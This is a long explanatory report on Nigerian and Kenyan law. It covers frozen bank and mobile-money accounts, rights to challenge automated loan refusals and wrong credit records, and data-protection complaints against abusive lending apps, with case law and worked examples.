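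Section 7(6) of the Money Laundering (Prevention and Prohibition) Act 2022 lets the EFCC and the Nigerian Financial Intelligence Unit (NFIU) stop an account or transaction for up to 72 hours without a court order. After that, they need an order from the Federal High Court. The police have no such power, as Abdu-Salaam Abbas & Co.'s *Can A Bank Place A Restriction On A Customer's Bank Account* (2026) explains.

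The police have often gone to magistrates for freezing orders instead, and higher courts have repeatedly rejected the practice. In businessman Aiman Mahfouz's Lagos case against Fidelity Bank, the Federal High Court told banks to stop enforcing freezing orders from magistrates, TheNigeriaLawyer reported. On 2 April 2026 the same court, sitting in Abuja, declared a magistrate's order against Chukwu Lincoln Ofodile void and ordered the police and four banks to lift the restrictions at once, according to TheNigeriaLawyer (2026).

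Templars' *Freezing Bank Accounts in Nigeria* (2025) cites a 2014 Supreme Court decision that everyone must obey a court order until a court sets it aside, even if the court that made it had no power to do so. A bank may therefore keep an account frozen even after the customer shows it the Ofodile ruling. It is safer to ask a High Court to set the magistrate's order aside, then serve the High Court's order on the bank and keep proof of the date.

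That proof can support a large damages award. A court cancelled the order against a businessman named Austin on 30 May 2022, and Guaranty Trust Bank received notice the same day but kept the restriction until 3 October. The Court of Appeal upheld ₦60 million in damages and added ₦300,000, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. Austin was without his account for 28 months, so the award comes to about ₦2.1 million a month.

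### When the bank acts on its own suspicion

Providers that freeze accounts without a court order usually rely on *Kuda Microfinance Bank v Blessing* (2024). A mistaken transfer put ₦5 million into Amarachi Blessing's account at Access Bank. She moved it to Kuda, an online bank, and withdrew much of it. Access Bank alerted Kuda, which blocked the remaining ₦2,114,450 and told her to contact Access Bank, according to Ekpenyong's *A Bank Can Temporarily Freeze a Customer's Account Without Court's Order*.

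The Federal High Court ruled for Blessing because Kuda had frozen her account without a court order. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in December 2024, according to Nga and Iroaganachi's *No Court Order Needed in Freezing of Bank Accounts*. Kuda's terms allowed it to freeze an account after a report of fraudulent or suspicious activity, and CBN rules from 2015 and 2018 allowed banks to restrict accounts after a fraud report. Blessing argued that a mistaken transfer isn't fraud, but the court found the freeze lawful. It also held that she should have waited for the investigation to end before suing, and ordered her to pay ₦100,000 in costs.

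Another division of the same court appears to disagree. In *FBN v DKN Investment* (2025), the police had a magistrate's order to inspect a customer's bank records and used it to make First Bank freeze the account. When the customer went to the bank to ask why a cheque had bounced, the police arrested him. The court upheld ₦10 million in damages and said that nobody can restrict an account without a court order. Abdu-Salaam Abbas & Co. expect the Supreme Court to prefer this view if the Kuda case reaches it.

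A trial judge could follow both decisions, although their results are easier to reconcile than their language. First Bank obeyed the police, while Kuda acted on its own contract and another bank's report. Nobody in the First Bank case mentioned the 2015 CBN rules.

A third case is closer to Kuda's. First City Monument Bank blocked Yusuf Sabitu's account for 393 days because it believed it had traced the proceeds of fraud to it. The Court of Appeal upheld ₦5 million in exemplary damages, which punish especially bad conduct, and condemned the bank's "arrogant display of power", according to Legalpedia's *First City Monument Bank Limited v Yusuf Sabitu* (2025). The case is useful to customers, but its value as a precedent is limited because the bank appealed only against the sums, leaving the trial judge's finding that the freeze was unlawful unchallenged. Sabitu also lost ₦1,605,000 in legal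 costs because he produced no evidence that he had paid his lawyer, so customers should keep receipts for their legal fees.

Nga and Iroaganachi raise a deeper objection to the Kuda ruling. Section 97 of the Banks and Other Financial Institutions Act 2020 requires the CBN governor to get a Federal High Court order before directing a bank to freeze an account. It seems odd that the CBN could let every bank freeze accounts without one. A bank would reply that section 97 limits only the governor's orders and doesn't affect what a customer agreed to in a contract. Neither side raised the point in the Kuda case, so it remains open.

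### A freeze based on a score alone

None of these rulings settles what happens when software blocks an account and nobody has complained. Kuda had a report from Access Bank. The 2015 rules allow a block "upon receipt of fraud complaint", and a high score from a bank's own model is hard to describe as one. The March 2026 circular and the Baseline Standards support automated action, but they refer to restricting or holding transactions, not whole accounts.

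A customer can therefore accept that the provider was entitled to hold one payment but dispute its right to block everything else. The provider's best defence is its contract. Kuda's terms, for example, also let it freeze the account of anyone who creates "risk or possible legal exposure" for the bank, which could cover almost anybody its model flags. The Central Bank of Nigeria's draft guidelines on authorised push payment fraud would strengthen the provider's position, because they would have institutions flag and restrict suspect accounts.

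Fairness is also a strong reason to hold only the suspicious payment. If ₦50,000 of a ₦500,000 balance looks suspicious, holding the ₦50,000 protects any victim of that payment. Blocking the other ₦450,000 makes sense only if the bank suspects that the account belongs to a fraudster, and it should have more than one odd payment to support that.

### Why the provider may not give reasons

Anti-money-laundering law bans providers from telling customers about suspicion reports because a launderer who learned of one could empty other accounts or destroy records. Lawyers often call such a warning "tipping off".

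The ban also affects customers whom nobody has reported. If a provider explained every freeze except those that followed a report, customers could infer a report from its silence. A cautious provider therefore sends everyone the same vague reply, and receiving one doesn't necessarily mean that a customer is under investigation.

But the ban protects the report and anything that would reveal it. It doesn't make the freeze itself a secret. Kuda told Blessing which bank had raised the problem. In *Abhulimen v Zenith Bank* (2025), the High Court in Abuja found the bank negligent for failing to notify a customer of a restriction, as Templars explains. A provider should normally be able to state:

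- the date the block began, and whether it covers one payment or the whole account;
- the contract term or rule it relies on;
- whether a court order exists, and which court made it, unless the order itself forbids disclosure;
- which documents it needs, and where to send them;
- how to complain, and by when it must reply.

A provider that gave these facts to every blocked customer would not reveal who had been reported. It can also ask where a payment came from, since providers routinely do. A customer told only "for security reasons" should ask for each item separately, because a refusal of one specific item is easier to challenge. The right to have a person review an automated decision, covered in the next section, may also help.

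### Getting an account released in Nigeria

The route depends on who asked for the block.

| Who asked for the block | What they need | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, after a fraud report | No court order, under the Kuda ruling | Evidence to the provider, then the CBN, then a High Court |
| The provider, because identity documents are missing | No court order | Send the documents |
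| The EFCC or NFIU | No order for 72 hours, then one from the Federal High Court | Ask for the order once 72 hours have passed |
| The police | An order from a High Court | Apply to a High Court to lift or set aside the order |
| The CBN's governor | An order from the Federal High Court | Apply to that court |

Customers rarely win disputes over identity documents. Guaranty Trust Bank refused to allow withdrawals from a company's dormant account before completing its identity checks, and a trial court awarded the company ₦20 million. The Court of Appeal overturned the award because the bank was following anti-money-laundering rules (Nairametrics, 2024).

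Suppose Halima sells fabric in Kano and has ₦460,000 in a mobile-money wallet. At 3 p.m. on Friday 4 December 2026, a new buyer sends her ₦180,000, bringing the balance to ₦640,000, and the wallet company immediately blocks all outgoing money. She writes to the company the same afternoon, attaching her identity card, the invoice, the delivery note and her messages with the buyer. She asks for the facts listed above and for the immediate release of the ₦460,000 she had before the payment.

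The wallet company has 24 hours to acknowledge the complaint. If it replies that another bank reported the payment, she sends that bank the same evidence, because the company is unlikely to release the money while the report stands. If it replies that the EFCC asked for the block, the 72 hours end at 3 p.m. on Monday 7 December, and she asks for a copy of the Federal High Court order. If there is no order, the company has no EFCC authority to continue the block, and she can cite the Adedamola ruling.

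The company's two weeks end on 18 December, after which Halima can complain to the CBN's consumer protection department. Her letter should also ask the company to finish its investigation by that date. Abdu-Salaam Abbas & Co. argue that customers needn't wait for an investigation before suing, but Blessing lost partly because she didn't wait. If the company misses the deadline, it would find it harder to argue that Halima's case is premature. Both the Federal High Court and the state High Courts can hear disputes between a bank and an individual customer.

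### Getting an M-Pesa account released in Kenya

Kenyan authorities that want to freeze suspected proceeds of crime normally need a court order. The Assets Recovery Agency, for example, applies to the High Court under the Proceeds of Crime and Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2009, and can do so without telling the account holder. The holder can then ask the court to change or cancel the order. But Safaricom can suspend an account under its own terms without a court order.

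On 23 October 2020, NCBA Bank reported that fraudulent transactions had moved money from its Loop accounts to 250 M-Pesa wallets. Safaricom traced KSh16.2 million and suspended the numbers. It also froze the two business tills of Anthony Mwangi Ngigge, an online trader, and barred him from registering new lines. He discovered this when he tried to replace a lost SIM card, and said Safaricom ignored his letter asking why. According to Nation.Africa's *Safaricom wins against trader it cut-off from network*, the High Court struck out his case without deciding whether he had anything to do with the fraud, because he hadn't first used other ways to resolve the dispute.

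The court also left Safaricom's power intact in an earlier case, *Lipisha Consortium Limited & another v Safaricom Limited* (Kenya Law, 2015). Safaricom stopped M-Pesa service to Lipisha, a payments company that reported 24,485 customers, without notice on 12 November 2015 because it believed Lipisha was handling bitcoin business. Safaricom restored the service within days, after Lipisha agreed to cut off the client that dealt in bitcoin. Lipisha asked for temporary orders to protect its service, telling the court that Safaricom was holding KSh4.8 million of customers' money.

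The judge refused. The contract allowed suspension without notice where notice wasn't practicable, and he thought Safaricom had only delayed access to the money. He urged the parties to go to arbitration, as their contract provided. A customer whose wallet has been blocked for a year could argue that this delay amounts to taking the money. The court didn't say how long is too long, and had no reason to, because the suspension in this case had lasted only a few days.

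A Kenyan customer should therefore go through the usual complaint steps first, even when the freeze looks plainly wrong: Safaricom within fifteen days of the block, then the CBK if the wallet is still blocked thirty days after the complaint. For a freeze, the customer should also:

- attach identity documents and proof of where the money came from, with sales records if a till is blocked;
- ask whether another company reported the account and, if so, send that company the same evidence and ask it to withdraw or correct its report;
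- ask for the records behind the block in a separate data request;
- take a blocked phone line to the Communications Authority.

A customer who notices the block late should point to the lack of notice.

A complaint about the phone line follows a separate process. In *Odhiambo v Safaricom PLC* (2022, Kenya Law), a case about a fraudulent SIM replacement, the Communications Authority argued that a customer must complain first to the company, then to the Authority, then to the Communications and Multimedia Appeals Tribunal, and only then go to court. Someone in Ngigge's position would need to complain about the line and the money at the same time, since unblocking the line wouldn't release the money.

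An account holder can still go to court in an emergency. The judge in the Lipisha case accepted that the High Court can grant temporary protection even when a contract sends disputes to arbitration, although the applicant must show a case likely to succeed. A modest request probably has the best chance. For example, a trader could ask the court to make Safaricom release everything except the amount that another bank says its customers lost.

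## Challenging a refused loan or a wrong credit record

Customers own the money in a frozen account, but neither Kenyan nor Nigerian law obliges a lender to make a loan. Data protection law still lets a refused applicant find out whether software made the decision, have wrong data corrected and ask for a person to review the refusal. These rights help most when the refusal was based on a mistake.

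### How one wrong record sinks an application

Many lenders use a scorecard, which adds or subtracts points for each fact about an applicant. Suppose Akinyi, a tailor in Nakuru, applies for a phone loan from a lender that refuses anyone scoring below 600 (an invented figure).

| Fact about Akinyi | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 480 |
| Steady money coming into her wallet for six months | +70 |
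| A balance that rarely falls to zero | +35 |
| The same phone number for over three years | +25 |
| Two earlier loans repaid on time | +30 |
| Four loan applications elsewhere this month | −20 |
| One loan recorded as unpaid | −40 |
| Total | 580 |

The app refuses her within seconds. She repaid the last loan on the list in August, but the company that received the money never updated its record. Without the 40-point penalty, she would score 620 and pass.

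Lenders often scale credit scores so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. In the earlier example, a lender charging KSh80 on KSh1,000 breaks even at a default rate of 7.4%. If that rate corresponds to a score of 600 and every 40 points doubles the odds, a score of 580 means about a 10.2% chance of default and 620 means about 5.4%. On a loan of KSh1,000, the lender expects to lose about KSh30 at 580 and make about KSh22 at 620.

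The error costs the lender money too, but the lender has little reason to look for it. Ten minutes of an employee's time probably costs more than KSh22, and few lenders will offer a review that loses money unless the law requires it.

More complex models have no table of points, because the effect of each fact depends on the others. The lender can still change the disputed record, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. Some lenders also automatically reject anyone whose record shows an unpaid loan, whatever their score, so a borrower with a wrong record will be refused until someone corrects it.

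### Kenya: the right to a new decision

Section 35 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act*, in force since 2019, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or significantly affects them. The section doesn't mention AI, so it covers simple scorecards and fixed rules as well as machine-learning models. Most phone loans probably fall under it. Kevin Mutiso points out in allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026) that no credit officer read the applications behind the 8.37 million loans Kenya's licensed digital lenders had paid out.

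There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person consents.

Lenders will usually rely on the contract exception. Whether it applies depends on what "necessary" means, because banks made loans for centuries without software. Reading 8.37 million applications, not counting refused ones, would take about 700 people a full year at ten minutes each, and the cost would use up much of the KSh80 earned on a small loan. A court would probably accept that automation is necessary for an instant loan of KSh1,000, but less readily for a KSh500,000 loan that takes a week to arrange.

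Consent is a weaker defence because, under regulation 4 of Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), it isn't freely given if the company presents it as a non-negotiable part of its terms, as lending apps commonly do.

The exceptions matter less than they seem to, because they allow the automated decision without removing the right to challenge it. Section 35(3) applies whenever a company takes such a decision. If the exceptions switched it off, it would protect only people whose lender had already broken the law, which seems an unlikely thing for Parliament to have intended. The lender must:

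- tell the applicant in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that software alone made the decision;
- on request, reconsider it or take a new decision "not based solely on automated processing";
- consider any relevant information the applicant sends;
- report in writing what it did and what the outcome was.

Applicants should ask for a new decision, because a lender could "reconsider" by running the same software again. The section gives the lender a "reasonable period" to respond but doesn't set a number of days. It also allows the applicant to ask "after a reasonable period" from the notice, where "after" is probably a mistake for "within". Applicants are safer asking promptly and repeating the request if the lender calls it premature.

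Regulation 22 adds that the lender must give meaningful information about the logic involved, work to prevent errors and discriminatory effects, and ensure that the applicant can obtain human intervention. However, it defines an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement", so a lender might argue that the regulation doesn't apply if a clerk clicks "confirm" on each refusal. But the Act itself uses the word "solely", and a clerk who never departs from the score adds nothing to the decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the European Union's top court similarly held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. That ruling doesn't bind Kenyan courts, but a lawyer could cite it because section 35 closely resembles the European rule.

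### Nigeria: similar rights and a conflict over consent

Section 37 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* applies in nearly the same circumstances and has the same three exceptions. The company must safeguard the person's rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. It does not have to send a written notice after each decision, so a Nigerian applicant has to ask. Section 34 entitles them to learn whether the company uses automated decision-making and what its consequences are.

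The lawyer Franklin Okoro, writing on Mondaq, thinks the contract exception covers instant small loans as long as the processing is neither excessive nor arbitrary. He adds that Nigeria has little case law on the Act, so neither side can be sure how a court would decide.

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (2025) issued its General Application and Implementation Directive on 20 March 2025, to take effect that September, according to LawPavilion. Article 18 requires consent before a company makes a solely automated decision with legal or significant effects, and it omits the Act's exception for contracts. A court would probably still let lenders use that exception, because an Act outranks a directive and article 18 applies "without prejudice" to the Act. The commission may be stricter when it handles a complaint, because article 17 requires it to scrutinise companies that rely on anything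 other than consent. Applicants who never agreed to automated scoring should therefore say so when they challenge a refusal.

The directive is more useful on response times. Where the Act sets no deadline, article 49 requires companies to act in good time, taking into account any time frame the person has given. The directive also includes a complaint form, the Standard Notice to Address Grievance, with boxes for inaccurate data and unlawful automated processing. The form gives the company 30 days, or until an earlier date chosen by the complainant. A lender might dispute that this limit is binding because it appears in the form and not in the article behind it, but the commission that wrote the form would also judge the complaint.

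| | Kenya (in force) | Nigeria (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Solely automated decision with legal or significant effects | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Exceptions | Contract, law, consent | Contract, law, consent; the directive asks for consent |
| Notice of the decision | In writing, as soon as reasonably practicable | None required after each decision |
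| Human review | New decision not made by software alone | Human intervention and the right to contest |
| Deadline for review | "Reasonable period" | None in the Act; the applicant's date or 30 days under the grievance form |
| Deadline for correcting data | 14 days | None in the Act; the same limits under the grievance form |

### What Kenya's data regulator expects of lenders

The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, classes AI credit scoring as high-risk. It asks lenders to:

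- assess the risks to people's data before using the system;
- disclose the scoring in their privacy notices;
- provide human review under section 35;
- explain the principal factors in a score on request;
- audit the model's results for bias regularly.

The note also classifies scores and predictions as personal data, which strengthens a refused applicant's request for their own score. Under the note, the reviewer should have the authority to reverse the decision. In the note's insurance example, a qualified person examines the claim afresh instead of checking that the software ran properly.

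The note is less clear about which data a lender may use. One example describes a lender's collection of contact lists and social media activity as a breach, because the lender could assess creditworthiness without them. But in the case study on credit scoring, a lender uses "social metadata" and the office does not object. The office may have meant to distinguish the content of someone's contacts from patterns of phone use, but a lender could exploit the ambiguity.

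The note does not bind lenders as a law would. It is presented as a minimum standard, but the penalties it mentions are for breaches of the Act. Much of it restates binding duties in regulation 22, which already requires human intervention, information about the logic involved and action against bias. The note adds detail, such as the bias audit and the fresh review. A lender that ignores this detail hasn't automatically broken the law, but it would have to persuade the same office that it met the duty in some other way. A complaint should therefore cite the Act and regulation 22 first, then use the note to show what they mean in practice.

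### The central bank's survey and its missing guidance

The Central Bank of Kenya (CBK) survey found that half of all institutions had adopted AI, most commonly for credit scoring. Business Today's *CBK Sets New Tone for Responsible AI as Financial Sector Embraces Automation* reports that Matu Mugo, the CBK's director of bank supervision, said in November 2025 that 93% of those surveyed had asked the bank for formal guidance. The article also reports that 59% named data quality and governance as a challenge, more than named any other. Akinyi was refused because of weak data quality and governance, which a better model wouldn't fix.

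The survey gives little reason to expect good explanations. According to Business Daily's *Most Kenyan banks AI-immature despite adoption, survey shows*, 67% of institutions were at an early stage, either only aware of AI or running small pilots. An executive at the Kenyan bank DTB writes in Mwanaspoti's *The AI governance Kenya needs for fair credit access* that few institutions using AI for credit had built in ways to detect bias, explain decisions or give customers redress. That seems to conflict with the 56% that reported taking measures to make their models explainable, but both can be true if "measures" includes buying a tool that staff can't yet use to answer a customer.

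Mugo said the CBK was writing a Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence, but as of early December 2026 it doesn't appear to have issued it. Ngugi's *CBK warns banks against use of AI to reject or approve loans* reports a warning from the CBK, but the warning gives refused applicants no right they can enforce. The data regulator's note is the only guidance lenders have on what human review should involve.

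### Five requests after a refusal

Suppose the lender refuses Akinyi on Monday 7 December 2026. She can make the first four requests that day, in one letter or email, with a copy of the receipt for the loan she repaid.

1. She asks whether software alone made the decision. If the lender replies that a person was involved, she asks what that person looked at and whether they could have approved the loan.
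2. She asks for her score, the main reasons for the refusal and the source of each. As a request for personal data, this has a seven-day limit, so the answer is due by 14 December. A useful reply would be "one loan recorded as unpaid, reported by a credit bureau". A reply such as "you did not meet our criteria" gives no reason at all.
3. She asks for the wrong record to be corrected. Under regulation 10, a company that accepts the error must correct it within 14 days of the request, so by 21 December. If it refuses, it must tell her within seven days and give reasons. Correction is free.
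4. She asks for a new decision by a person. The law sets no date, so she proposes 21 December. The reviewer has to consider the receipt she attached, so the lender needn't wait for the credit bureau to update its file.
5. If she has no proper answer by early January, she complains to the data protection commissioner. A complaint filed on 4 January 2027 could take until 4 April, since the office has ninety days.

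Akinyi should avoid applying to several other lenders while she waits. They may see the same wrong record, and each application could lower her score further.

A Nigerian applicant would make the same requests in the grievance notice and give a date for the reply. They don't have to use the notice before complaining to the commission, but it creates a clear record. The commission must acknowledge a complaint within seven days. If it opens a case, the lender normally has 21 days to respond, and the commission must announce its decision within seven days of making it. The directive sets no time limit for the investigation between the lender's response and the decision. Applicants should also act early because, when a contract never goes ahead, article 21 requires companies to destroy the data within six months unless they have a justifiable reason to keep it for a legal claim.

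If the data was right, a human reviewer can refuse the loan again. The applicant then at least knows the reason and can wait for recent applications to stop counting against them or build a longer repayment record.

A borrower refused because of ethnicity or sex may have a constitutional claim. The data regulator's note cites Article 27 of Kenya's Constitution, on equality, as grounds to challenge discriminatory AI decisions. The borrower will need more than suspicion to prove the claim, but the list of factors behind the score may supply some evidence.

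### Correcting a credit bureau's record

Akinyi's lender can fix its own decision, but the next lender will still see the wrong record until the credit reference bureau changes it. Kenya's three bureaus are TransUnion, Metropol and Creditinfo. Nigeria's three are CRC Credit Bureau, FirstCentral and CreditRegistry, and its central bank keeps a separate credit register. An error may appear in one file and not in another, so the borrower should send a data request for each report.

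The credit report should name the lender that supplied the entry. The borrower should write to that lender and the bureau on the same day, attaching a receipt or statement that shows the repayment. If the borrower writes only to the bureau, the lender's next regular update could restore the error.

In Kenya, the lender and the credit bureau each have 14 days to correct a record. Section 40 also requires the lender to take reasonable steps to tell anyone it shared the record with. While the bureau checks the facts, the borrower can ask it to restrict the disputed entry under section 34. Regulation 7 gives the bureau 14 days to restrict the entry and notify anyone who received it. The bureau might refuse because other lenders need the information, since the Act allows some use of restricted data to protect other people's rights or the public interest. The borrower should then ask it to mark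 the entry as disputed.

In Nigeria, section 34 gives borrowers the right to have inaccurate data corrected and to have its use restricted while the company deals with the request. Under article 36 of the directive, the borrower pays nothing to fix an error that a company made when entering the data. If the company says the borrower had a chance to check the data, the company must prove it.

Borrowers in both countries can also dispute an entry directly with the credit bureau, under Kenya's Credit Reference Bureau Regulations of 2020 and Nigeria's Credit Reporting Act of 2017. An adviser should check the time limits in those texts before quoting them.

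The correction to ask for depends on the error. Someone who repaid late should ask the bureau to change "unpaid" to "paid late", because the law doesn't entitle them to have a true record erased. Someone like Wanjiru, listed for a loan that a thief took out in her name, should ask the bureau to delete the entry. In either case, it makes sense to get written confirmation and request the report again a month or two later.

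### How often scores are wrong, and for whom

The best-known measurement of errors in credit records comes from the United States. For a 2012 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check 2,968 of their own credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one error that could matter to a lender. After the errors were disputed, 21% of all participants had a report changed, 13% saw a score change, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. Rates in Kenya and Nigeria could be much higher or lower, because their bureaus are younger and many of the loans are tiny. Still, the American figures suggest that a borrower who suspects an error has a fair chance of being right, and that fixing it changes the lender's decision only in a minority of cases.

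Even with correct data, a credit score predicts repayment better for a group than for one person. Björkegren and Grissen (2020), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, matched call records from a South American phone company to customers' repayments. Customers in the fifth that their model rated riskiest were 2.8 times as likely to default as those in the safest fifth. That is useful to a lender, but if 5% of the safest group defaulted, 14% of the riskiest would. A lender that refused the whole riskiest group would then turn away 86 people who would have repaid for every 14 who would not.

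A more accurate model can also benefit some groups less than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) compares older statistical methods with newer machine-learning ones on the same American mortgage records. The newer methods predicted default more accurately overall, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from them. Mortgages are very different from phone loans, so the study doesn't show whether Kenyan and Nigerian models have the same problem, but it is a reason to check them.

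It is hard to check whether a lending model is fair, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 900 in each group would repay. The model approves 810 of those 900 men but only 675 of those 900 women, perhaps because more of the women share a phone and so have a thinner history. It also approves 43 men and 36 women who will default. The lender finds a default rate of about 5% among borrowers of each sex and concludes that the model is fair, yet it has refused 225 women who would have repaid, compared with 90 men.

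The data regulator's note recommends bias audits but doesn't name a measure, so a lender could pass with the first calculation and skip the second. One remedy is to lend small sums to a random sample of refused applicants and see how many repay. More of them will default than the lender's usual borrowers, but a few hundred loans of KSh1,000 would be cheap for a large lender. The results would also show the lender which good customers it was losing.

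### Would giving reasons help people cheat?

Lenders object that applicants who know why they were refused will fake whatever the score rewards. Some inputs are easy to fake. Two friends can send the same KSh5,000 back and forth ten times so that each wallet shows KSh50,000 received. If a lender announced that incoming money was worth 70 points, some people would do this, the score would predict repayment less accurately, and honest borrowers would pay for the extra defaults.

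In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020) paid people according to how a rule scored their phone behaviour, and some changed their behaviour when they learned the rule. Once people knew the rules, those that gave less weight to easily changed behaviour worked better than ordinary ones. Lenders can therefore protect a score by choosing inputs that are hard to fake. Keeping the score secret is easier but less reliable, since people can probe it by applying repeatedly.

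Refused applicants also need less disclosure than the objection assumes. Akinyi has to learn that the lender counted an unpaid loan against her, but not that it lowered her score by 40 points or that the cut-off was 600. She could cheat only by forging a receipt, which the lender can check. If other applicants respond by repaying their loans on time, the lender benefits.

American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and credit scoring there has thrived. The European Union's top court went further in February 2025, after a phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how her data had been used, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough. It suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material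 to the regulator or court, which would decide what she could see.

Kenya and Nigeria could divide disclosure between the applicant and the regulator without new legislation. The applicant would be told the main reasons for the refusal, the data behind them and whether correcting that data would change the result. The regulator would see the scoring model's weights and cut-off if a dispute required it. Lenders have a better case for withholding reasons when they refuse a loan on suspicion of fraud, because a fraudster who learns which signal led to the refusal could use that knowledge in another attempt. Even then, the lender can confirm that software made the decision and have a person review it.

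## Acting against abusive lenders

Lenders are fairly free to refuse a loan, but the law limits what they can charge and how they can collect. Many victims of abusive lending apps never borrowed anything. Lenders call them after getting their numbers from a borrower or the borrower's phone.

### How the abuse works

Lenders that shame borrowers into repaying rely on both software and staff. A lending app asks for access to the phone's contacts and copies the list to the lender's server. When a repayment is late, the collection system queues the borrower, then sends messages in bulk or gives a collector numbers to call. Collectors choose whether to phone the borrower's employer or mother, and what to threaten. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner (ODPC) fined the lender Whitepath KSh5 million. According to Techpoint Africa, there had been nearly 150 complaints that the company read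 customers' contacts without permission and sent unsolicited messages.

Borrowers supply other numbers themselves, since application forms often ask for a guarantor or emergency contact. The software accepts any working number without asking its owner. Staff can also misuse data without an app. Kenyans.co.ke's *Lenders Risk Paying Compensation for Sharing Clients' Financial Data Without Consent* describes a borrower whose lender allegedly emailed his financial records to a shared inbox at ABC Bank and sent them to his colleagues and guarantor. The ODPC found no lawful basis for this.

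Managers choose the charges, and software applies them to everyone. If an app advertises KSh5,000 for 14 days at 20% but deducts the KSh1,000 fee in advance, the borrower receives KSh4,000 and repays KSh5,000, so the true cost is 25% for two weeks. If the system also adds a late fee every day, the debt can grow quickly without anyone looking at the account. Techweez's *How a Digital Lending Loophole Turned a KES 300K Loan* (2026) describes a KSh300,000 loan that turned into a KSh500,000 payment.

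A loan that nobody requested can result from identity theft, as in Wanjiru's case, or from a wrong number in the lender's records. Some Nigerian apps have also paid money into people's accounts as soon as they registered, then demanded it back with charges. These payments don't need an employee's approval, but someone configured the app to make them.

Automated lending can also give loans to people who can't afford to repay them. Kenyan lenders raise a customer's limit based on past repayments without fully assessing whether the customer can afford more debt, according to TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans*. Someone who borrows from one app to repay another appears to be a reliable customer to both.

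### What Kenyan complainants have won

Peter Mbugua and two other men never borrowed from Credit Watch Investment, but a borrower had listed them as guarantors or emergency contacts without their consent. They received repeated calls and messages telling them to make sure the loan was repaid, some with veiled threats. In December 2023 the ODPC ordered the lender to pay each man KSh300,000.

Credit Watch appealed, claiming it had followed sections 28 and 29 of the Data Protection Act, which cover collecting data and notifying the people concerned. It also argued that getting consent was the borrower's job and that nobody had proved the sum. The High Court dismissed the appeal on 8 November 2024, according to MZIZI Africa, which publishes summaries of Kenyan privacy decisions. Lenders therefore can't easily shift the duty to get consent onto their customers.

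Dennis Caleb Owuor complained in November 2024 that an agent of Whitepath kept calling him about a loan he had supposedly guaranteed. Whitepath never answered the regulator, so the commissioner treated his account as undisputed, according to Mwanaspoti's *Digital lender Whitepath fined again for data privacy violation*. MZIZI Africa reports that on 21 February 2025 she found that the lender had no lawful basis for using his data and ordered it to pay him KSh250,000. The money was payable to Owuor rather than the state, although press reports call it a fine.

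Anderson Waithaka Maina did less well in a similar case. He received texts from a lender trading as TumaCash, demanding repayment of a loan he had never taken. He contacted the company to dispute the debt, but the texts continued. On 10 December 2025 he complained to the ODPC, asking for his data to be deleted and for compensation for distress. The office wrote to TumaCash six weeks later and got no reply.

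ODPC's *Anderson Waithaka Maina versus Payablu Credit T/A Tumacash Limited* (2026), decided on 11 March, applied section 25 of the Act, which requires data to be used lawfully, fairly and transparently. The commissioner found TumaCash liable because it had offered no justification, and she issued an enforcement notice. She refused compensation without giving a reason.

Four other decisions from 2025, which MZIZI Africa also summarises, show how widely the awards vary.

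| Complainant and lender | What happened | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Ngatia Maina, Whitepath | Over 50 calls about a loan he hadn't agreed to guarantee | KSh50,000 |
| Lucy Minage, Chapeo Capital | Persistent calls and texts about a stranger's loan | KSh50,000 |
| Anne Arina, Bestcash (trading as Zuri Cash) | Constant calls and messages, though she wasn't a guarantor | KSh200,000 |
| Eric Njuguna, Chapeo Capital (ZK Pesa) | Named as guarantor on unverified information | KSh250,000 |

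These sums follow no obvious principle. Stephen Maina received more than 50 calls but was awarded a fifth of what Owuor was. Whitepath admitted in Maina's case that its agents had behaved unprofessionally, which may have reduced the award. In Njuguna's case the commissioner also recommended prosecuting a second respondent, apparently the person who had supplied his details, so someone who names a friend as guarantor without asking risks prosecution too.

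Lenders also gain little by answering investigators dishonestly. Platinum Credit has to pay KSh400,000 for unsolicited marketing, and the commissioner recommended prosecuting its directors for giving false information, according to TechTrendsKE's *Platinum Credit Ordered to Pay KSh 400,000 for Privacy Breach*. But TumaCash ignored the regulator and paid nothing.

Complainants should therefore name the sum they want and give evidence of the harm, such as screenshots, a call log and a short statement from a colleague who saw the messages. Each person contacted should file a separate complaint, because the award belongs to whoever suffered the breach. A borrower who still owes money can complain too, though winning doesn't cancel the debt. The public summaries of these cases don't record whether the lenders paid.

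### Can the data commissioner award money at all?

A High Court judgment of 12 November 2026 has put all these awards in some doubt. The ODPC had ordered a clinic, Nutrihealth, to pay a patient KSh1.25 million after she found a camera pointing at the examination table. Justice W.F. Andayi cancelled the award because the ODPC had decided the case without a hearing (Rijo, 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*).

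The judge also pointed out that section 65 of the Data Protection Act entitles victims to compensation but does not give the commissioner the role of deciding whether they suffered harm. The commissioner's power to order payment comes from a 2021 regulation. The judge left the regulation's validity to be decided in a separate case, in which the Attorney General can be heard.

Until a court rules on that, the regulation stands and complainants can still ask for money. But lenders now have a better reason to appeal, and they had already won on procedure. MZIZI Africa reports that in June 2025 the High Court allowed Premier Credit's appeal against a KSh700,000 award over promotional messages because it found the ODPC's process fundamentally flawed.

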